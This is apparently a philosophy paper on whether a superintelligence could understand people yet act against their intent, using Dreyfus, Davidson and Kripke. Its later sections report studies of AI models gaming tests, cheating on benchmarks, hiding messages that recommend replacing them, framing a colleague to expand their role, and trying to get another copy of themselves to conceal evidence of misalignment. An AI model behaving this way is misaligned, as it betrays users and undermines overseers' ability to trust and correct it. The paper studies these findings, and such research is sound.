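Malík bases his argument on Hubert Dreyfus's view that intelligence like ours depends on having a body. He rejects John Searle's attempt to show that a computer couldn't have motives at all.

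### The frame problem

Suppose you make a cup of coffee in the kitchen and carry the cup into the living room. Malík expects everyone to say that of course the coffee came too, because it was in the cup. An old-fashioned AI program that stores the positions of the cup and the coffee as separate facts would not infer this. It would have had trouble even earlier, when you poured in the hot water and it had to work out which of its facts about the kitchen to change.

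This is the frame problem, which in its narrow form concerns programs that reason in formal logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules: painting an object changes its colour, and moving an object changes its position. Someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. We would conclude that the object is now blue and in the garden, but the program can conclude only that it is in the garden, because it has no rule stating that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged.

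The programmer could add a rule for every property that each action leaves unchanged. With M actions and N properties, this takes almost M × N extra rules, so a program with 100 actions and 500 properties would need nearly 50,000. Researchers eventually found better methods, based on the assumption that things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the narrow problem as more or less solved.

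Philosophers worry about a wider version of this problem. Suppose a robot takes a teacup with a spoon in it out of a cupboard. The spoon has also moved, but the robot might not check, because its task has nothing to do with spoons. It can't check everything it believes each time it moves an arm, so it has to check only what is relevant, and that depends on the task. It matters that the cup is now within reach of the teapot if the robot is making tea, or that part of the shelf is now empty if it is cleaning the cupboard.

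Marvin Minsky of MIT proposed giving a program descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, each listing the facts that normally matter in that situation. Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, objected that the program would first have to recognise that it was at a birthday party. It would need another description to tell it which facts were relevant to recognising parties, and so on without end. He concluded that the whole approach was mistaken and that storing more facts wouldn't help.

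Malík connects this with the control problem. He thinks the paperclip machine fails to notice which consequences matter to the person who gave the instruction. He accuses Bostrom and Yudkowsky of treating the frame problem, once considered a defect of AI programs, as a permanent feature of artificial minds. He argues that a machine with general intelligence would have overcome it. He is right, but a paperclip machine that understands its designers and is indifferent to them doesn't have the frame problem.

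### From rules to bodies

The argument that Malík builds on Dreyfus goes further, and would count against the indifferent machine too if it worked. It has roughly these steps:

1. Applying a rule takes some understanding of how to apply it. If that understanding were always another rule, there would be no end to the rules, so intelligence must finally rest on practical skill.
2. Facts don't arrive labelled as relevant or irrelevant. We understand a chair through its connection with tables, sitting and the rest of human life, and we can't list all these connections.
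3. People can tell what is relevant because their bodies have needs, which divide the world into things that help to meet those needs and things that don't.
4. A general intelligence therefore needs a body through which it deals with the world.
5. A superintelligence with a body would live in the same world as we do, and that world would shape its values through its body.
6. So its values would not differ very much from ours.

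Malík illustrates the second step with an example from Dreyfus. You ask for a glass of water and someone hands you milk. For a moment after the first sip you taste neither milk nor water, only something odd that you may want to spit out. Once you realise it is milk, it tastes like milk. What you perceive depends on the context you bring to it, so a program couldn't assemble the experience from separate facts about the liquid.

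The first two steps make a strong case against writing intelligence out as a list of rules and facts, which most AI researchers no longer try to do. The step from practical skill to bodies is weaker. A system can learn a skill without rules, and whether that learning requires a body with needs is a separate question.

Dreyfus himself gives some reason to think that a body isn't enough. In the 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks built mobile robots that consulted their sensors instead of keeping an internal description of their surroundings. Dreyfus thought this an important advance, but the robots responded only to a few fixed features of their environment, rather like ants, and couldn't learn from experience that something new had become relevant. Dreyfus describes this ability to learn with an idea from the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. As we learn our way around a city, the streets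 themselves come to look different, because we have learned to make finer distinctions rather than stored a growing list of facts.

The last two steps are weaker still. Many parasitic wasps live in our world, have bodies with needs, and lay their eggs inside living caterpillars. If they were intelligent, we wouldn't expect them to share our views on how caterpillars should be treated. Malík accepts that bodies can vary a good deal and that a superintelligence with a different body might have different motives. He denies only that the difference could be as great as Bostrom and Yudkowsky suppose, because he thinks beings whose values conflict with their environment don't survive for long. But that pressure favours staying alive and securing resources, two of the aims Bostrom expects a dangerous machine to have anyway, and it doesn't obviously favour kindness to humans.

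The superintelligence's body would also matter. If it consisted of a data centre with some robots, it would need electricity, cooling and spare parts. It would share our planet but have no use for food, breathable air or company.

### Relevance without a body

Current language models test the fourth step. If you ask one whether the coffee came along with the cup, it will answer yes, and it will usually answer yes about the spoon too. It also handles many other everyday situations that nobody described to it in advance. Most of these models have never had a body, and they don't get hungry or thirsty.

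They manage this without the kind of database that caused the trouble. A language model has learned from huge amounts of text what usually matters in situations like the present one, so it doesn't have to check through sentences about the kitchen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whose article predates these systems, mentions philosophers who argue that the frame problem can arise for neural networks too, but it no longer stops language models, at least in everyday cases. In 2021 Malík doubted that a true superintelligence could rest on a neural network alone. He may still be right about that, but language models make it hard to maintain that a system without a human-like body can't tell what is relevant.

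A defender of Dreyfus could reply that the models got their sense of relevance from us. People with bodies wrote the text, and they mentioned the spoon only when it mattered, so the training data already contained the sorting that Dreyfus attributes to bodily needs. This seems largely right about where the ability comes from. But it means that a machine can learn what is relevant without having a body, provided the writers had bodies. The machine also doesn't have to acquire the writers' needs along with their sense of relevance.

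The better reply is that a language model could do very well on situations like those in its training text and then treat an unfamiliar one in a way that no person would. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus point out in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, written long before language models existed, that any set of examples can be extended in many ways, and that a network will extend it as we would only if it shares our sense of which cases are alike. They suggest that for this it might need a human-like body, with our needs and emotions. In the old story about tanks, a network learned to recognise cloudy weather instead of tanks, extending its examples in a way that its makers would never have considered.

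That possibility is serious, but it doesn't help Malík, who needs to show that a machine without our kind of body couldn't be generally intelligent. The brothers' argument supports the view that such a machine might be capable and still generalise strangely, which is close to Yudkowsky's worry.

Dreyfus would also have warned against expecting too much from early success. His brother compared such optimism to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. Answering questions about cups doesn't show that a system could run a country. But this warning applies to forecasts about what language models will become, not to the claim that a mind needs a body to know where the coffee went.

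### What researchers have measured

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) compared 78 neural networks that process images by measuring which pictures each network represented as most similar to one another. Networks that performed well on a wide range of tasks tended to match each other more closely than weaker ones did, despite differences in design and training. The paper also used captioned pictures to compare image networks with language models, and found that better language models matched the image networks more closely, even though they had learned only from text. Huh and colleagues suggested that capable systems are converging on a shared representation of reality.

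The agreement between language and image models was still low, at about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by Fabian Gröger and colleagues, found that some of the usual measures give larger networks higher scores whether or not the networks agree more. Much of the apparent agreement about the overall arrangement of concepts disappeared after Gröger's team corrected for this, but the networks still agreed to some extent about which items are close neighbours.

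Changde Du and colleagues compared models with people in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2025). They gave models three objects at a time, asked which was the odd one out, and collected 4.7 million answers about 1,854 objects. From these answers they derived 66 dimensions that accounted for the models' choices. Many of the dimensions were easy to interpret, and the objects grouped together much as they do in human judgements, though not identically.

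These results count against the idea that artificial minds will have completely alien concepts. They are weaker evidence about how far all minds must converge, because the models learned from human writing or from pictures that people chose to take. They are hardly evidence about motives, because minds that share concepts can still want different things, as a butcher and a vegetarian do.

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without ever seeing a human game. Lisa Schut and colleagues, in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), searched its internal workings for concepts missing from human play. They tested four leading grandmasters on positions that illustrated these concepts, showed them AlphaZero's choices, and tested them again on new positions, where the grandmasters did better. With only four players, the result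 is only suggestive, but it seems that a machine can have concepts that the best human experts lack, and that those experts can learn them.

The researchers kept only concepts that another, weaker network had been able to learn. Conitzer's concern is that humans may be unable to learn some concepts, and the study therefore doesn't show how many of AlphaZero's are of that kind. It does show that minds with the same goal can use different concepts, since AlphaZero and the grandmasters were all trying to win at chess.

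More direct evidence about motives may come from research on the characters that language models learn. *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), by Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah of the AI company Anthropic, argues that a model trained to predict human writing learns to imitate many characters, because it must predict what each would say next. Later training then selects and refines one of these, the helpful assistant. On this account, the assistant behaves in human-like ways because its makers built it from human characters. The paper doesn't claim that the character explains everything the model does, and it leaves open whether the underlying network has aims of its own.

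In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Christina Lu and colleagues looked for such characters inside three openly available models. They recorded the models' internal activity as the models played 275 roles. The roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the usual assistant. Consultants and evaluators were among the closest, and ghosts and other fantastical beings were among the furthest. Some conversations, such as those with emotionally distressed users, could move a model away from the usual assistant.

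If this account is roughly right, Bostrom's exception for copied brains covers more than he had in mind, because text is also a human template, though a looser one than a brain scan. This fits Heylighen's view that language models pick up values along with knowledge, and it supports Malík's conclusion better than his own argument from embodiment does. But human writing includes tyrants and swindlers as well as helpful consultants, so a human-like character isn't necessarily a good one. Training that rewards results, as AlphaZero's did, could also move a system further from its human template, and the system might still talk like a person while its motives changed.

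## Whether a mind can differ radically from ours and still understand us

Malík thinks that Bostrom and Yudkowsky give two inconsistent explanations of why a superintelligence would depart from its makers' intention, and that both are essential to their case. The first is that the machine might interpret its task correctly but have no motive to carry it out the way we meant. The second is that it might be so different from us that it can't see which facts are relevant.

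This is the strongest form of his charge of incoherence. He bases it on the philosopher Donald Davidson's argument that we can understand other speakers only if we share most of their beliefs. If Davidson is right, a mind radically different from ours wouldn't understand us.

### How Davidson explains understanding

Suppose you arrive in a Czech village without knowing any Czech. You notice that people say "Prší" when it is raining and hardly ever otherwise. You guess that "Prší", said by someone at some time, is true if and only if it is raining near that person at that time. Davidson thought that a theory that produced a correct statement of this kind for every sentence of a language would let you understand its speakers. A language has endlessly many sentences, so the theory has to derive these statements from a limited stock of words and ways of combining them. Malík explains that Davidson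 took truth for granted in order to explain translation, reversing the approach of the logician Alfred Tarski, who had defined truth by taking translation for granted.

What people say depends on what they believe as well as on what their words mean. A villager who says "Prší" on a dry day may have mistaken a neighbour's hose for rain, or you may have misunderstood the word. If the villagers could be wrong about nearly everything, "Prší" might even mean that the sun is shining, and the villagers might usually be wrong about the weather. Davidson's principle of charity rules this out. You start by assuming that most of the villagers' beliefs are true by your own standards, and you can identify particular mistakes only after you have made sense of most of what they say.

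The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides charity into two principles. Coherence requires you to find the speaker's thoughts reasonably consistent, and correspondence requires you to assume the speaker is responding to the same features of the world that you would.

An assumption that interpreters have to make could still be false. Davidson answers that beliefs get their content from whatever normally causes them, so a belief normally caused by rain is about rain. Lepore (1998), in *Conceptual schemes*, takes this to imply that "others cannot differ too much from us about what it is they believe".

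But any belief has many causes. When a child sees a fox and says "fox", the causes include the fox, the light bouncing off it and a pattern on the child's retina. Davidson thought a second person was needed to settle which of these the word is about. An adult sees the same fox, sees the child react to it, and reacts to both. The cause they share is the fox, not the pattern on the child's retina. Davidson called this triangulation, because it involves two speakers and an object in a world they share.

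Davidson also imagined an interpreter who knows everything. To understand us, it would have to use charity, so it would find most of our beliefs true by its own standards. Since it is never wrong, most of our beliefs really would be true. Davidson meant this as an argument against scepticism, but Malík thinks a superintelligence would be in much the same position and would also have to find us mostly right.

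### From shared beliefs to shared motives

Malík's argument from Davidson goes roughly like this:

1. Understanding what people say requires sharing most of their beliefs.
2. A superintelligence can do whatever people can do, so it can understand what we say.
3. It therefore shares most of our beliefs.
4. Those beliefs depend on dealing with a world that includes other people.
5. A superintelligence therefore can't differ radically from us, and its motives can't be very different from ours.

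Malík can ignore the objection that Davidson simply assumes his all-knowing interpreter could understand us, because Bostrom defines a superintelligence as better than us at practically everything, which includes understanding people.

The third step is weaker than it sounds. Most of our beliefs are about ordinary matters, such as cups holding coffee or winter being colder than summer. A slave owner and an abolitionist in the same town agreed on nearly all of these but still disagreed about slavery. The agreement can also be lopsided, since a superintelligence might share almost all our beliefs while we share only a tiny part of its beliefs, much as an adult shares most of a toddler's beliefs about the kitchen.

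A machine may not need beliefs in the full sense to understand us. Malík argues that a machine without consciousness would have no beliefs, so it would have nothing to project into our statements and wouldn't really be interpreting them. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests avoiding such disputes by talking about a system's models and goals instead of its beliefs and desires. Even a thermostat plausibly represents one temperature and aims at another. A machine that accurately modelled what people mean and what they will do next could outwit them whether or not it had beliefs.

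The last step is the most problematic because it moves from beliefs to motives. Chalmers points out that an AI system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal. Two minds can agree about what has happened and still want different things to happen. The following table therefore treats similarity in beliefs and similarity in motives separately.

| | Motives like ours | Motives unlike ours |
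|---|---|---|
| Beliefs mostly like ours | A helpful colleague | A paperclip maker that understands its designers and is indifferent to what they meant |
| Beliefs mostly unlike ours | A well-meaning machine that misjudges what would help us | A machine that can't make sense of us, and that we can't make sense of |

The control problem depends only on the top right-hand cell. If Davidson is right, nothing in the bottom row can understand us. Bostrom can accept this, and it somewhat helps his argument, because a machine that could outwit billions of people would have to understand them and so would belong in the top row.

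Malík's incompatibility claim therefore works against some of his opponents but not others. If Muehlhauser and Helm's Golem Genie follows instructions literally because it can't understand us, it belongs in the bottom row, and it is hard to see how it could be better than us at everything. Bostrom's machine differs from us in its motives, and a radical difference of that kind doesn't conflict with understanding us. Malík gets a contradiction only by using "radically different" to mean both a difference in motives and a difference that prevents understanding.

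### Charity about preferences

Malík could still rescue his argument by showing that the top-right cell is empty. His best support is Davidson's later extension of charity, which Malík doesn't use. Davidson came to think that an interpreter has to work out what people mean, believe and want all at once, and can do this only by assuming that they mostly want things the interpreter also finds worth wanting. If so, we couldn't interpret a being whose preferences had nothing in common with ours, and we would have no grounds for saying that it wanted anything.

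The reason for the extension is that we can't tell from a single choice which of many combinations of belief and desire produced it. Suppose a machine will give up to 2 kilos of steel for a ticket that pays out a box of paperclips if it rains tomorrow. It may think the chance of rain is 20 per cent and value the box at 10 kilos, since 0.2 × 10 = 2. Or it may think the chance is 80 per cent and value the box at 2.5 kilos, since 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.

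But we could learn more by offering the machine another ticket, which pays out the same box if it *doesn't* rain. If it will give 8 kilos for that one, the two tickets together are worth 10 kilos to it, so that is the value of the box, and it must put the chance of rain at 20 per cent. Frank Ramsey worked out a similar method in the 1920s, and Davidson drew on it. The calculation assumes that the machine is consistent and values the box equally in any weather, but not that it likes anything we like.

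A defender of Davidson could reply that this already takes something for granted about the machine's preferences. If they could depend on the weather, the day of the week and the colour of the ticket, almost any series of choices would count as consistent. An interpreter has to assume that the machine doesn't make distinctions like these for no reason, and what counts as a reason depends partly on our own sense of what matters. This seems right, and it suggests that completely chaotic preferences would make no sense to us. But a paperclip maximiser's preferences aren't chaotic, because it always wants more paperclips, and anyone who watched it for a few weeks could work that out.

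People also understand others without sharing their aims, as when a fraudster uses his knowledge of customers' fears about old age to sell them worthless pensions. Malík gives the example of bats. We may never know what it is like to be a bat, but zoologists discovered that bats find their way in the dark by echolocation, which helps us work out what a bat is trying to do. Malík thinks the example shows that we could come to understand a superintelligence with a different body. It also shows that we can understand an animal's motives, such as a bat's desire to eat moths, without sharing them.

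The fraudster is the better of these examples, because Davidson doubted that animals without language have beliefs at all. A critic could fairly object that the fraudster isn't very different from his victims either, since he also wants comfort, respect and a pension. The same may be true of every mind we could interpret. The control problem would remain, because the fraudster ruins his customers even though he shares nearly all their motives. Sometimes a shared motive causes the conflict, as when two kings both want Milan.

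Malík concedes something similar near the end of his article. He says he has shown only that a superintelligence's motives wouldn't be very different from ours, which he expects to make it much more predictable. He says he hasn't settled whether it would be motivated to follow our instructions. So his view allows for a superintelligence that understands us perfectly well and does something else. That is one of the two explanations he began with, and it doesn't require a superintelligence to be radically different from us.

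### What makes it a fact that a machine has one goal

So far the argument has assumed that there is a fact about what a machine wants. Davidson's teacher W. V. Quine gave a reason to doubt such assumptions. He imagined a translator who has to learn a completely unknown language by watching its speakers. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, he concluded that no translation could be uniquely correct. Saul Kripke raised a related doubt about rules in a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein.

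Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 plus 57. You answer 125. A sceptic says that by "plus" you have always meant "quus", where

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

Suppose you have only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Every sum you have done fits addition, but it also fits "quus", a function that gives the same answer as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If you meant quus by "plus", you should answer 5 when asked for 68 + 57. Kripke's sceptic accepts that 68 + 57 = 125, but he asks what fact about you makes it true that you meant addition, and he argues that nothing in your past use of "plus" settles it.

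Goals raise the same problem. In the earlier example, a paperclip machine could run its factory normally, run it day and night, or cover the Earth with factories. Suppose a second goal matches the designers' goal below a billion paperclips, but above that depends only on the number of paperclips. Both goals rank the first two plans in the same order. If the machine's training included only those two plans, its record fits both goals equally well, even though the goals differ enormously in how they rate the third plan.

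This raises two problems. The first is how to find out which goal the training produced, which researchers can investigate by testing systems in situations their training didn't cover. The second, which the sceptic raises, is that there may be no fact to find out. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applies his argument to language models and concludes that a model based only on finitely many past uses can't capture what an expression means. That seems too strong as a claim about what such models can do, because children also learn to add from finitely many examples and then get new sums right. Kripke's sceptic could accept that a child or a machine will reliably answer 125 and still ask what makes that answer correct.

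The obvious way to answer him is to consider what the machine would do in new cases. Engineers can discover this much more easily than an interpreter in a foreign village could. Chalmers notes that Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour as evidence, while the philosopher David Lewis allowed his interpreter all the physical facts about a person. Nobody has those facts about a human being, but engineers can know nearly everything about the calculations inside a neural network, and they can change those calculations and observe the effects.

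Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play Othello and found that its internal activity recorded which pieces were on which squares. When researchers changed that record so that a black piece became a white one, the network made moves that suited a white piece. This is good evidence that the network represents the board. In another experiment, researchers altered a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then generated advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". It is hard to say what this model believes about the tower, and there may be no exact answer.

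Both experiments were about beliefs, and Chalmers says this way of altering facts doesn't yet extend to goals. He thinks there are still no broad, reliable methods for reading off what an AI system believes and wants.

Better methods might not satisfy Kripke's sceptic anyway. What someone would do includes their mistakes, and Kripke argued that you can't separate the mistakes from the rest without already knowing which rule the person is following. Suppose our machine stops making paperclips whenever the temperature in the factory reaches 40 degrees. Its goal may be to make paperclips, with a part that overheats, or the goal itself may include an exception for high temperatures. A complete list of its behaviour would be the same in both cases.

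For the designers, though, that distinction matters less than whether the machine would cover the Earth with factories if it had the chance. If it did, the harm would be the same even if philosophers could describe its goal in several ways. The control problem therefore remains despite the rule-following problem, but it can be restated as the question of how the machine will extend its training to new situations and whether people can do anything about it.

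Bostrom's argument that a machine would protect its goal works best if the goal has a definite content. If training leaves that content partly open, we can't confidently predict from the argument alone what the machine would protect in a situation that neither it nor anyone else had considered. The goal its designers intended is also partly open, since they had probably never asked themselves whether a paperclip 20 nanometres long should count.

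### Correction and the reading of rules

Wittgenstein thought the puzzle arises from treating every rule as something we have to interpret. Any course of action fits a rule under some interpretation, and each interpretation would itself need interpreting. *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) explains that he therefore connected following a rule with custom, training and agreement. On Kripke's reading, 125 is the right answer to 68 + 57 because the community accepts it and corrects people who say 5.

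If that is roughly right, it explains how people come to follow rules in the same way, and why a superintelligence might be harder to correct. A pupil who insists on 5 gets corrected, and if he persists, people don't trust him to keep accounts. This works because most people react to the same training in much the same way, and because no single pupil can overrule everyone else. We can't assume either condition would hold for a superintelligence. On this view, the community would be correct in judging that the machine had misapplied its goal, but the machine would change only if it accepted the correction or people could impose it.

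Some recent work addresses a more practical form of the problem. Developers now often write principles for a model, have a model judge answers against them, and use its judgements in training. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) identifies two sources of ambiguity in this process. Rule-writers may leave a rule vague or inconsistent, and even a well-written rule may be read differently in different contexts. Both kinds of ambiguity pass into the training signal. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that a principle can be perfectly clear and still not determine what to do in a particular case.

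Even a fairly clear rule, such as "never help anyone deceive another person", seems to forbid helping with a surprise party, which its developers surely didn't intend. They could add an exception for harmless deceptions, but then somebody would have to decide which deceptions are harmless. A model that shares most of our beliefs will usually guess what the developers would say, and if it also cares what they would say, it will go along with it. A machine with other aims could make the same guess and still choose whichever reading suited it.

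## What tests of current AI systems show about understanding and motivation

Researchers can test whether any existing AI system understands what people want but does something else. They have to show that the system can state the intended goal, that it acts against that goal, and that it was able to achieve it. Otherwise, the system may have misunderstood what people wanted or been unable to do it.

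*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes ImpossibleBench, a benchmark of programming tasks whose tests contradict the written specification. A program that follows the specification will fail, so a model can pass every test only by breaking a rule. A model that passes them all is very unlikely to have broken the rule through incompetence. It might still believe that the tests take priority over the specification, so somebody has to ask it or read its reasoning to find out.

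### Agents that couldn't have known

The early experiments don't meet this standard. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game, with the coin always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes another of their experiments, in which an agent learned to open chests with keys. In places with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. In an older experiment, an agent rewarded for keeping the number of visibly dry tomatoes low learned to put a bucket over its head.

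The tomato agent's specified goal differed from the intended one, and the key collector learned a goal that differed from both its specified and intended goals. But neither agent understood what keys are for or why people water tomatoes. These experiments show that training can produce the wrong goal, but they don't show what a system would do if it understood the right one.

Language models can describe what keys are for. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested them on similar small grid-based puzzles. Training them directly on the reward reliably raised the visible score, but a hidden measure of safe performance did not improve and sometimes got worse.

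### Asking the model about its own conduct

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) comes much closer to a proper test. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, asked OpenAI's o3 model to write a program to do a certain calculation very fast. o3's program returned the correct answer that the scoring system had already worked out, instead of doing the calculation itself, so it appeared to be almost infinitely fast. METR then asked o3 ten times whether its plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" all ten times.

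On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its conduct did match the user's intention, so those cases may be misunderstandings. METR also tried adding instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs. Human testers also had a financial incentive to score well on METR's tasks, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in this way.

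One weakness of the test is that o3 answered after the event, and people often recognise on reflection a wrong they didn't notice at the time. To partly address this, METR had OpenAI search the private reasoning from 2,752 earlier queries. METR read the reasoning that the search ranked most suspicious and found that it described the cheating much as o3's output did. Another possibility is that o3 treated the tasks as a kind of game in which finding loopholes is fair. METR takes this seriously and concedes that the story about scientists was somewhat contrived.

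*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a one-week project by a software engineer, tested whether o3 cheats because it misunderstands its instructions. On a task about speeding up a training program, o3 cheated in all 10 runs, according to another model that judged the transcripts. Clearer instructions didn't reduce the cheating. The engineer then added the sentence "Any attempt on cheating will result in disqualification", and o3 cheated in only 3 of 10 runs. If the warning had no effect, a difference this large would occur about three times in a thousand.

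So o3 responded to a change in incentives but not to a clearer explanation. This is how we would expect an indifferent machine to behave, rather than a merely literal one. The result isn't conclusive, because o3 may also have inferred from the warning that this wasn't a game where loopholes are fair. When the engineer rewrote the task as a casual request from a colleague, with no warning, o3 went back to cheating.

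o3 can be indifferent to what the user intended without wanting a high score the way a person might. METR points out that o3 received no reward for its scores in these tests. Training had presumably rewarded cheating, and o3 carried the habit over to similar tasks. This behavior is still enough to answer the conceptual objection from critics such as Mitchell, who found it implausible that a capable machine would defeat the purpose of a request, because it would have the common sense to see what it was doing. On at least one task, o3 produced a plan and could also say that the plan went against what the user wanted. A real system can therefore understand an intention without acting on it, even if o3 is nowhere near a superintelligence.

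### How common the behaviour is

o3 didn't cheat in most of METR's tests. Across HCAST, a large set of METR's software tasks, METR found cheating in 0.7 per cent of runs, though it may have missed some. On RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research tasks, cheating was more than 43 times as common, or about 30 per cent or more of runs. One likely reason is that o3 could read the whole scoring function in RE-Bench. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder.

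Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, looked beyond programming. They built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users wouldn't want. In one, a sales assistant was short of its quota on the last day of the quarter and could reach it only by recording invalid sales. In another, an email assistant had to decide which messages its user should read, and one of them recommended replacing the assistant with a better one. The researchers compared how often it hid that message with how often it hid a similar message about replacing different software, so general carelessness wouldn't count. (They counted negative differences as zero, however, so chance variation could only push the score up.)

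Every leading model tested gamed the task at least sometimes in most settings. Grok 4 did it most, and the two Claude models did it least. The most informative comparison was between four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made one model by giving the other further reinforcement learning in reasoning. This training raised the rate of gaming by between 32 and 170 per cent. The average increase was 43 per cent in settings without programming and 301 per cent in settings with it. Some of the weaker models couldn't have carried out the more complicated tricks, so part of the increase reflects greater ability. But the pattern is roughly what one would expect if rewarding results teaches a model to pursue the score. Models gamed the task substantially less, but didn't stop entirely, when they were allowed to give up or explicitly told not to exploit the flaw.

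By June 2026, AI models were cheating often enough to spoil one of METR's main measurements, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
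| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

METR regards none of these figures as a robust measurement, and the range for the middle one alone runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, although it notes that the wording of the tasks can affect the rate. The figures show that Sol cheated on many of the longest tasks but not why it did so, and METR says it was mainly testing ability, not alignment.

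METR's view of Sol's misconduct is more favourable than one might expect. Sol was fairly open about its cheating, and OpenAI found other incidents and reported them to METR. METR therefore thinks OpenAI would probably also notice something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. But the incidents included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR says it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.)

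### Whether cheating spreads to other conduct

A model that cheats on programming tests is a nuisance to its users, but it is more worrying if learning to cheat also changes how it behaves elsewhere. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat in some of the company's own training environments went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals.

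Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce this at the UK's AI Security Institute with openly available models. In one version, the prompts described the loopholes and told the models not to use them, while the training rewarded using them. All four models learned to cheat, but the wider misconduct was inconsistent. The worst results came from a test in which a model working for a trading firm could expand its own role by framing a human colleague for breaking the law. One small model, trained on documents that described the loopholes and then with reinforcement learning, framed the colleague in 65 per cent of trials. In a second training run of the same model, the rate was 39 per cent, and both runs had much lower rates of misconduct on most other tests. Other researchers have trained models to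 cheat often without finding any wider misconduct.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer effect in a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. They trained the model on programming problems with faulty tests until it cheated nearly every time, and its behaviour on unrelated evaluations got worse. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case, it learned to cheat just as well but behaved about as well elsewhere as models that had never learned to cheat. This technique, called inoculation prompting, didn't measurably help the models that Golechha and colleagues tested.

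The cheating was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from what the model associated with it. That fits the view of Marks and his colleagues that training selects a character from the many that a model has learned from human writing. A model that learns to cheat against its users' wishes may become more like a character who would do that, and pick up that character's other bad habits. Heylighen expects values to come in such bundles. This can help when training selects a decent character, but it also means that one badly chosen reward can do wider damage.

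Jose and Stastny then tried to change the association before the reinforcement learning by training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws. This seemed to work, because the model spoke favourably of cheating, defended that view in debates and approved of examples of its own cheating. But once it had learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models that had never seen the documents. Its scores for misconduct ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, against 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. The documents had already made it somewhat worse on one of the tests, so they may have strengthened the association they were meant to break. Either way, the model's stated opinion of cheating poorly predicted how further training would change its behaviour.

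### Whether there is a stable goal behind the behaviour

Some of the cheating looks more like a reaction to difficulty than like the persistent pursuit of one goal that Bostrom describes. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) used everyday stories to find a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a task going badly. In three models this pattern grew stronger as failures accumulated, and on difficult or impossible programming tasks it rose in the turns before the model cheated. Reducing the pattern moderately made one of the models, Qwen, cheat less, but reducing it a lot made Qwen read failing tests as passing, which replaced a problem of motivation with one of understanding. In another model, GPT-OSS, the pattern was no stronger before cheating than before an honest failure, so it can't fully explain why models cheat.

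Agents can also pick up a change of goal from other agents. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) put models in charge of a fictional hedge fund and told them to maximise its profits. Recent models mostly kept to this goal even under pressure to do something else. But when they started from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted from the goal, they often drifted the same way.

Researchers disagree about whether more capable models have more stable preferences. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and found that a utility function fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. On that evidence, language models were becoming more like the agents in Bostrom's argument.

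In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) replied that fitting a function to a fixed set of choices is too easy. They took 100 of the outcomes, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, and had models choose between every version and each of 30 unrelated outcomes. A model that prefers an outcome to some alternative should also prefer an improved version of that outcome to the same alternative. A set of seven comparisons passed only if the model never chose a better version less often than a worse one. The table gives the percentage of sets that passed for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

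| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| Standard | 41.3 | 58.6 |

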